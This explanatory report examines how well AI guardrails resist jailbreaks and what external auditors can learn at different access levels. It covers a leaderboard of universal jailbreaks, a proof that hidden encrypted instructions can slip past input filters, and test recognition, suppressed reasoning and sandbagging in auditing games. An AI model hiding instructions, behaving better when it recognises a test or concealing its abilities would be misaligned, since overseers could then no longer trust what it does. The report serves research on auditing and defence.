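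In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared companies more fully in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for FAR.AI. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known methods and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
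|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four companies have since released newer models or may have changed their filters. The differences are still striking because the team says publicly documented defences would have prevented these weaknesses.

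The zeros are consistent with AISI's findings because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out some of the strongest methods, those that adjust an attack in response to the system's answers. Together, the results suggest that the best filters stop most attacks that someone could assemble from public sources, but not a skilled team that keeps adapting its approach. Against the other two models, even the public methods often worked.

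Anthropic, which has published more about its filters than most developers, later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

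In that passage, Amodei doesn't say what the standard is or how far short the filters fell. The decision makes sense even if the filters haven't got any worse, because the same miss rate becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Anthropic can tolerate some misses when the model behind the filter can provide little more than a textbook does, but not when it can do the work of a weapons specialist.

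### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, even better training can't produce a filter that catches everything. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter can tell the two sources apart. The theorem's main premises are that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it has no access to the model's internals, and that time-lock puzzles exist.

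A time-lock puzzle is a calculation that takes a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on it, but that its creator can solve quickly. The usual version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which means starting with r, squaring it t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The number n is the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the remainders run 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

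Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 6 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 60, then divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut takes moments, while the full calculation takes far longer.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide an instruction. When a language model writes text, random numbers determine which of the likely tokens it picks. An attacker can replace those numbers with an encrypted instruction. Without the key, good encryption is indistinguishable from random numbers, so the resulting prompt looks exactly like an ordinary harmless one. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't detect the instruction.

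The assumption about puzzles is the least doubtful of the three. Cryptographers have studied the squaring version since 1996. A large quantum computer would break it, but newer versions may resist one.

The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model also fits current practice. Anthropic's final design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier built from the smaller Haiku 4.5. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because a developer could use it in place of the model and would also have to make the filter safe. Their argument is less convincing for narrow filters. A classifier that excels at recognising weapons chemistry can't replace a general assistant, and a company might pay for a powerful one in that area alone.

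The main theorem doesn't cover filters that check the answer. If the hidden instruction produced a readable recipe for a poison, an output filter could catch it even after the request had got through. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but only where the harm isn't apparent from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that output filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. Harmful instructions that a person has to read and follow will often be easy to recognise, although they may be disguised.

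Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of the model in their proof contrived, and nobody trains a chatbot to recover random numbers from the wording of a prompt and spend a long time squaring them. They argue, however, that weaknesses that looked equally artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million through the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any existing model has the weakness. The theorem rules out a guarantee that would cover every possible model. It doesn't estimate how often filters fail on real models, and the universal jailbreaks that AISI found are better evidence of that.

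Current filters most clearly violate the assumption about internals. A probe reads the model's activations, so it isn't limited to the prompt and the answer. Once the model in the proof has decrypted the instruction, the instruction must be represented somewhere in its calculations, where a probe might detect it. The theorem neither establishes nor rules out that a simple linear probe would succeed. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. A developer can put a probe inside its own model, but a business that rents the model over the internet and adds its own filter usually sees only text.

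## Why outsiders cannot tell how well a guardrail works

A business that adds its own filter at least knows that the filter is there. A member of the public types a request and gets an answer or a refusal, often with no sign of which guardrail was responsible. Three premises together suggest that someone in this position can't judge how well a guardrail works:

1. Members of the public see only a system's final outputs.
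2. Different combinations of guardrails can produce the same outputs.
3. Those combinations fail under different conditions.

If all three are true, two systems can get the same score on a test and then behave very differently when something changes.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to two systems, and each answers six of them. System A has strong instruction tuning and no filter. System B has weak tuning, so its model alone would answer 60, but a filter stops 54 of those answers.

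| Condition | Harmful requests A answers | Harmful requests B answers |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 6 | 6 |
| Without B's filter | 6 | 60 |
| After fine-tuning that leaves each model willing to answer 500 | 500 | 50 |

A business might run B without its filter, a software fault might disable the filter, or a request might concern a subject the filter doesn't cover. In any of these cases, B answers ten times as many harmful requests as A. In the last row, a customer's fine-tuning has removed many of both models' refusals, but B's filter still stops nine in ten harmful answers, so A lets through ten times as many as B. The figure for B is optimistic, because a filter that catches 90% of one set of answers may catch a smaller share of another.

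A business that plans to fine-tune its model should therefore prefer B, and one that plans not to use a filter should prefer A, but neither can tell this from the test.

Outsiders have different levels of access to a system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that trusted auditors and regulators typically see some of its internals. Other researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs.

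Outputs can also contain clues, though unreliable ones. An answer that stops in mid-sentence may have triggered a filter, and a stock message looks different from a refusal in the model's own words. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of closed systems find it hard to tell what caused a refusal. A separate check may have caught the request, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut the answer off.

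Outsiders can still prove that a guardrail fails with a single confirmed harmful answer. It is much harder for them to prove that it works, even if they care only about the system as sold.

### What a clean test proves

If a system answers a harmful request with probability p, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

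(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A small number of tests can easily miss a problem. Someone who sends 100 harmful requests to system A has a 55% chance of seeing no failure.

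Serious faults in a good filter are rarer still. Paid red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's two-stage cascade at a rate of 0.00878 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 10,000 queries would reveal 0.0878 vulnerabilities on average, so the chance of finding none is e^(−0.0878), or about 92%. At one query a minute, that would take a person about four weeks of full-time work. A tester would need about 341,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

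This calculation assumes that every query has the same chance of success. A skilled tester does better by adjusting each request based on the previous reply, starting from methods that nearly worked before, and concentrating on subjects where the developer has probably done least. The rate is also an average over all participants, including those who never came close. A clean result from an expert team is therefore stronger evidence than the 92% suggests. How much stronger depends on the team's skill, which is hard to judge from its report.

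The 3/n rule can also make a test look more informative than it is. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but a system is likely to handle most of a thousand rewordings of one question in the same way. The bound applies only to the kind of request tested, so 3,000 English requests without a failure would be little evidence of how well the guardrail works in Quechua.

### What companies withhold

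Outsiders could test less and learn more if they knew how a developer had built and measured its guardrails. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, called indicators. The table shows how its findings relate to guardrails.

| Information | What it would help an outsider judge | What the index found |
|---|---|---|
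| Base model | How much the tuning changed | Five companies release their main model's weights; no indicator asks for the base version |
| Training data, including tuning data | Which requests the developer taught the model to refuse | Average scores of 31% for how companies acquire data and 15% for its size and contents |
| Tests of trained safeguards | How much harm the safeguards prevent | Three companies publish results; none publishes enough for others to repeat the tests |
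| Filter thresholds | How readily the filter blocks an answer | No indicator covers them |
| Change log | When the model changed | All 13 publish one, but at least six disclose no system for labelling and retiring versions |

Seven companies publish "risk thresholds", but these are for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, not when a filter should block an answer.

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish test results, and even these may not distinguish the effect of one guardrail from another. OpenAI compared its o3 model with a helpful-only version. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the detailed scoring behind the index, credited the company for this comparison but noted that it showed the combined effect of refusals and monitoring and didn't evaluate the refusal training itself.

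The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This was partly because the test became harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, but some companies also disclosed less. For GPT-4, OpenAI had described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, issued warnings and closed accounts. For o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a one-sentence statement that the model can refuse to use its image tool.

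The index covers models current in May 2025, and some developers have since published more. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, gives harmful-answer rates with and without the system prompt. Outsiders need this kind of comparison, but they still have to trust the company's figures.

Companies give competition and security as reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the indicators was proprietary. Google argued that details such as the amount of computing used in training could help both rivals and attackers reconstruct its methods. The security argument is reasonable for a filter's exact threshold, because an attacker who knew it could work out how far to lower a request's score. It is much weaker for the results of tests with each guardrail switched on and off, because they show how well a guardrail works but not how to get past it.

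### Systems that change between tests

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI gives each model a general name, which always points to the latest version, and dated names, which point to fixed versions. Someone who uses the general name may start a study on one version and finish it on another. Programmers who connect their own software to the model can avoid this by choosing a dated name. OpenAI gives at least three months' notice before it withdraws a dated version, but once the version is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

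A change log helps only if it covers everything that affects the answers. To earn the point for a log, a company has to list new features, fixes or performance improvements in each version of the model. It could do that without recording changes to a filter or system prompt, which can also alter the results considerably. Anthropic, for instance, loosened Fable 5's biology filter without a new model. It announced that change, but anyone who tested Grok while xAI's retired instructions were running, and again a week later, tested two different systems with the same name.

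Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by repeating a test, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose an update cuts a system's failure rate from six in 1,000 to three in 1,000. A tester would need to send about 7,800 harmful requests to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Few outsiders can send that many every time they suspect an update.

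### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a third system, C, answers two in 1,000 harmful requests when it recognises a test and 22 in 1,000 when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of a tester's requests, its measured rate per 1,000 is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6

This is the same score A and B received. But real users would get harmful answers at nearly four times that rate, assuming the model never misclassifies them as testers.

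Test requests can be easy to recognise because they are often tidier than real messages, arrive without any earlier conversation, and come from public collections that the model may have been trained on. None of the 13 companies in the index reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests of ability it publishes. Training data can also include collections of harmful requests.

Recent evidence is mixed on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, it often affected the model's choices, but Hsu and Arnesen found that models handled restrictions worse in tests than in real use. A test score could therefore make a guardrail look better or worse than it is.

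An outsider has little chance of finding out which. The audit's finding depends on evidence about the model's internal processing, which the public doesn't get. OpenAI gave o3's users only summaries of the model's reasoning, and a summary might leave out the one line that identifies the test.

### Rules that deter testers

Testing a closed model requires an account, and the terms of service usually forbid the requests a safety tester needs to send. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies' policies in March 2024 and found that the terms for leading systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited much safety research, such as attempts to get past guardrails. If a company closes a researcher's account, the researcher can't continue the test or any other work that depends on the account.

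The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the most active in doing so. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its system plagiarised images. Because Midjourney gave no refunds, such suspensions could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

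Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation, and a company could argue that a tester did this by breaking its terms. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

The evidence for a wider deterrent effect is partly anecdotal. Longpre et al. drew on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, withheld most details to protect researchers' identities, and gave no count of suspensions. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But the threat of suspension can deter people even when companies seldom act on it. Some researchers studied milder problems or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others preferred models such as Llama, which they could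 run on their own computers without risking an account. That may be one reason why so much of the evidence about refusals comes from small open models rather than the systems most people use.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them for research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research, and would offer a transparent appeal if it suspended one by mistake. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid other people's data.

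One objection to the proposal is that attackers would claim to be researchers. The legal promise guards against this well because its protection depends on what someone did, not on who they say they are. A person who used a harmful answer to hurt someone, or sold the method, would have broken the rules and get no protection. The promise also covers only civil claims by the company, so prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

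Accounts are more difficult, because a company has to decide whether to suspend one before it knows what the user intends. The group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reduce companies' power to favour friendly researchers, unless the companies could choose only a few friendly universities.

Before the paper appeared, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In the 2025 index, OpenAI earned the point for a safe harbour, but the scorers were still unsure whether it covered problems with the model's behaviour. The company's public bug bounty paid up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks.

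In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour protects researchers only when they test companies that have joined.

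Leading developers have kept more control over outside testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some amounts to as little as five to ten hours a year. At that pace, a member would need three to six years to work the 30 hours that one red-teamer needed to find the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final filter design. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. This is reasonable for a dangerous method, provided the company doesn't use it to delay embarrassing results.

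A safe harbour would let more people test, for longer and on more sensitive subjects, but even a fully protected tester would need deeper access to tell system A from system B.

### Whether public use is enough scrutiny

Public use tests a guardrail on a scale that no auditor can match. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a fault that affects one in a million would occur about ten times daily. Vadlamani and colleagues accept that everyday users reveal failures that controlled tests miss. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, its replies were public, and xAI had to explain them the next day.

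This works best for faults that are common, visible and unwelcome to the user, such as needless refusals. Harmful compliance is often none of these. Someone who wanted help with a poison and got it has no reason to complain, and most chatbot conversations are private, so nobody else sees the answer. People outside the conversation may not realise that an AI was involved. For example, Anthropic, not the police, traced the false murder tip to Claude.

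Public complaints also don't give a failure rate, because only the company has the records to estimate how many harmful requests people made. Ten harmful answers posted online might come from a thousand harmful requests or from ten million. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. OpenAI collects ratings and complaints from users but, according to Stanford CRFM, publishes no summary of them.

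## What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

A developer can find out how much a guardrail matters by switching it off and repeating the test. An external auditor, a person or organization outside the company that tests the system or checks the company's claims, can do this only if the developer cooperates. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can check some claims with only a customer account, but there is at least one that no access a company could grant may be enough to establish.

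### From the public interface to the training records

The public interface is the chat window or paid connection that any customer can use. With it, an auditor can send 1,000 harmful requests and count how many the finished system answers. If the developer switches the filters off, the auditor can send the same requests to the tuned model alone and learn how many of the refusals came from the model itself.

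A helpful-only model has no trained refusals either. It shows what someone could get from the model after defeating every guardrail, such as answers to exam questions on weapons chemistry. Unlike a base model, it follows instructions, so a low score probably means that it lacks the knowledge. But companies don't always supply a model that fits this description. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that developers used terms such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" without clearly defining them. Meta's supposedly unrestricted models still refused some requests, so an auditor should check for leftover refusals before attributing a low score to a lack of knowledge.

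Customers may see only a summary of a model's reasoning. An auditor with access to the full text can look for signs that the model treated the request as a test or withheld an answer it could have given.

Token probabilities can show an auditor how close a model came to complying with a request it refused. If a model refuses one request 100 times in a row, its chance of complying could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. An auditor who can see the probability of each possible first word may learn from a single answer whether the chance of a compliant opening was 2% or 0.0001%.

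An auditor with access to activations can train a probe, as Cao and colleagues did, to check whether a model that no longer refuses harmful requests still distinguishes them from harmless ones. An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model further, often through the developer's own system, and count the refusals that remain. Access to the base model lets an auditor compare it with the tuned model token by token and measure how far into an answer the tuning has an effect.

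Training records cover the data, the reward signals and the developer's notes on what it changed, and they can point to a fault before anyone sees its effects. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) give the example of Facebook's News Feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional posts, and the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learnt of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned it at the start, as could an auditor who had seen OpenAI's decision in 2025 to reward GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings.

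*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to the model into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal signals as well) and white-box (the whole model). It adds "outside-the-box" access for documents, data and internal test results. Papers apply these labels differently. The 2024 paper treats fine-tuning as a white-box method, or close to it, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore can't tell from the label alone what the auditor could do.

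### How filter-off access separates two systems

The two imaginary systems described earlier each answered only six of 1,000 harmful requests, System A because its tuning was strong and System B because a filter compensated for weak tuning. An auditor could never distinguish them by sending more requests of the same kind, because both fail at the same rate.

With the filters off, 200 requests are enough to tell A from B. A should answer about one of them and B about 12. If the requests are varied enough to count as independent, an auditor who concludes that the system is A after five or fewer harmful answers, and B after six or more, will be wrong less than 2% of the time.

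The same comparison shows how much of B's safety comes from its filter. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that black-box access hides a system's components, so outsiders can't study its filters separately. The auditor still has to trust that the developer removed only the filter and left the weights unchanged.

Switching off the filter doesn't show how much harm an answer could do. To assess that, Bowen and colleagues want tests of the model's dangerous abilities without any guardrails and tests of its refusals with them, and each result affects how the other should be interpreted.

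| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Little risk, even if the developer publishes the weights | Possibly safe to release, but the guardrails need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | Possibly safe to offer online, if the developer protects the weights and limits fine-tuning | Not ready for any release |

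The team had no helpful-only models, so it used scores on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models would answer them, as a rough lower bound on what the models knew. It then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models of the time, knew about the same amount of chemistry, with scores of 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it shows that an outsider with a well-chosen test can sometimes estimate what a company hasn't disclosed.

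### Three dimensions of access

An auditor needs information about the model and enough time, as well as access to the model itself. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these three needs and combine them into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, a helpful-only version, reasoning text, filters on or off | Topics included in and left out of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, filter performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
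| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days |

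Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "black-box model access and minimal information", but it gives an auditor far more than a customer gets. AL1 would be enough to distinguish System A from System B. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the audit. They also believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

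According to the paper, companies can clearly achieve AL2. The paper also says that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. External evaluators also had little time, about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mainly find obvious faults.

Extensive access in one dimension may be of little use without the others. An evaluator with five days can't use 1,000 pages of internal test results. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give a precise estimate from fewer queries. Charnock and colleagues still conclude that the dimensions don't appear to be substitutes. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Backdoors are very hard to find by querying the model,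 even if the auditor has the full training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale with a confusingly similar name. Its four AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends giving auditors access in proportion to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance.

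### Matching a claim to the access it needs

Following that rule means starting from the claim. The table gives the least access that could test some common claims about guardrails.

| Claim | Least access that can test it | What an auditor with less would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system refuses these requests | Public interface | Nothing, for these requests on this day |
| Refusals survive the loss of the filter | Filters off | Which refusals came from the model |
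| Someone who got past every guardrail would gain little | Helpful-only model, ideally with fine-tuning | Abilities that refusals conceal |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises tests | Reasoning text, perhaps activations | Why the model refused |
| Tuning changed more than the first few words of an answer | Token probabilities from the tuned and base models | How likely the model was to continue a bad start |
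| Refusals survive a customer's training | Fine-tuning | What happens to the refusals after the sale |
| The filter interrupts one ordinary exchange in 2,000 | Records of real traffic | How real requests differ from test requests |
| Training gave the model no hidden aim | Possibly training data, and even that may not be enough | An aim that rarely affects the answers |

Deeper access doesn't replace shallower access. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data, or the same training procedure, can produce many models that behave differently. Even with every record the company has, an auditor would still need to query the finished model to find out what it does.

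An auditor needs the training records to interpret a model's reasoning text. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave as before. The evaluation group METR (2026) therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding such training. An auditor who sees only the reasoning can't check whether a developer has avoided it. METR's guidance on assessing the risk of losing control of AI includes analysing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

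Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. Suppose a contract allows at most one harmful answer in 1,000 harmful requests, and an auditor sends 1,000 and gets none. The system passes if the law presumes that it complies. But if the law presumes that it doesn't, the evidence is too weak, because by the 3/n rule the developer would need about 3,000 clean tests. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore gives it a reason to give auditors more access, since providing training records or results with the filter off may take less work than running thousands more queries.

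### What auditing games have found

The last claim in the table is the hardest to test, because a model with a hidden aim could give acceptable answers almost all the time. Researchers study the problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit the scoring system used in training, and four teams tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access. A team with the weights and the training data found the aim, and the team that could only query the model over the internet did not.

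That is suggestive, but only one team had the restricted access, and it may have failed for other reasons. A team with both the weights and the training data also can't show which one mattered. The distinction matters to a company that might be willing to share only one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that AISI and its partners ran. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless even with every guardrail off. The planting team made five versions of an open model. Two sandbagged. The other three did not, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

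The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and read their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Probes for deception correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also reacted to the decoy habits, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. With these, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but their score of two out of five was still worse than guessing.

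Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score either way. However, the planted sandbagging may have been unusually easy to remove, and one team of auditors is too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

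*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that the same audit can run many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways, which produced 56 models. They trained all the models not to confess. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

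The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary chat alone. It did best, at between 51.6% and 58.0%, when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for the target and passed back the replies. Tools that read or altered the target's activations did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% for one way of planting the behaviour in models with weaker training against confession, and barely changed it for the other. They lowered success by nearly four percentage points on average in models with stronger training.

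In one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts by chat, eight of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and 15 of 16 with the best querying tools. None of the tools that used activations revealed another planted behaviour, unfailing praise for researchers from Anthropic, but the varied queries revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts in two of the models.

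The agent's failure to use the evidence it had was part of the problem. In one case the tool displayed a topic directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable agent might do better, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new. Some of the "black-box" tools also required more than the public interface, because they needed control over the format of the text that reaches the model. No tool gave the agent the training data. Having that data may be why white-box access looked so much more useful in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

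On the models that were hardest to audit, the agent found the behaviour in 22.2% of investigations, averaged across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a developer's training happened to hide an aim that well, an auditor would have little chance of finding it with any of these kinds of access.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues published their argument before any of these games were run. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a small fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. The results also depend on how the auditor words the requests. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box testing can find a failure, but it offers little help in fixing the failure beyond adding it to the training data.

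An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes would push the model towards a failure, instead of finding them by trial and error. Internal signals may also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs can't do well. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might slant its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with only the outputs can collect answers that look fair, but one with the activations can check whether any classifier can use them to detect that the user has revealed a liberal or conservative view. If none can, the model would be unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that view.

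This would be better evidence than many fair-looking answers, but auditors will seldom get it. A capable model almost certainly represents a view that the user has just stated, whether or not the view affects the answer. The classifier would find that representation, and the auditor would still have to test what the model does with it.

Cen and Alur, writing later the same year, agree that black-box access is not always enough. They propose it as the minimum because it reveals the fewest secrets, costs little, and allows the same test on every model. They would often add token probabilities or other information, but consider access to the whole training process unnecessary in many cases. The two papers disagree about how much more access an auditor should get, and neither measured the benefit of each addition.

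### Where the returns diminish

Goyal and colleagues measured this in November 2026. They varied three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power, which they represented by the size of the probe (the small network that did the auditing). The lowest level of access was the model's output. Higher levels added token probabilities or a similar raw score, then the activations of one layer after another, working back towards the input. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

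The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. The second was to detect a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. The third was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

The table gives error for the first task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two it gives AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

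| Task | More queries | More access | A bigger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| A cheating developer | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Raised the score from 0.50 by about 0.19 in all | Rarely helped, except with the smallest probes |
| Lies by language models | Added 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | First layer added 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

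In the first task, detecting unequal treatment, queries replaced access almost completely. Unequal treatment is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. Queries could not replace access when the developer cheated, however many the auditor made. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, because the developer had chosen a plausible output to send.

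In lie detection, extra transcripts usually only partly made up for missing activations. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer, they averaged 0.92, so access to one layer improved detection more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. With 3,000 transcripts and the layer's activations, they averaged 0.98. Detection from the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the one model on which more transcripts could fully make up for the missing activations. A rule that set the necessary access based on tests of Gemma would set it too low for Mistral.

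These results support both sides of the argument. Some access beyond the outputs was essential for two of the three tasks, as Casper and colleagues would expect. In lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the single layer closest to the output, so the auditor would have lost very little if the company had refused access to the other layers. For the cheating developer, however, the layer closest to the input still added 0.05, so the benefit of further access doesn't always diminish.

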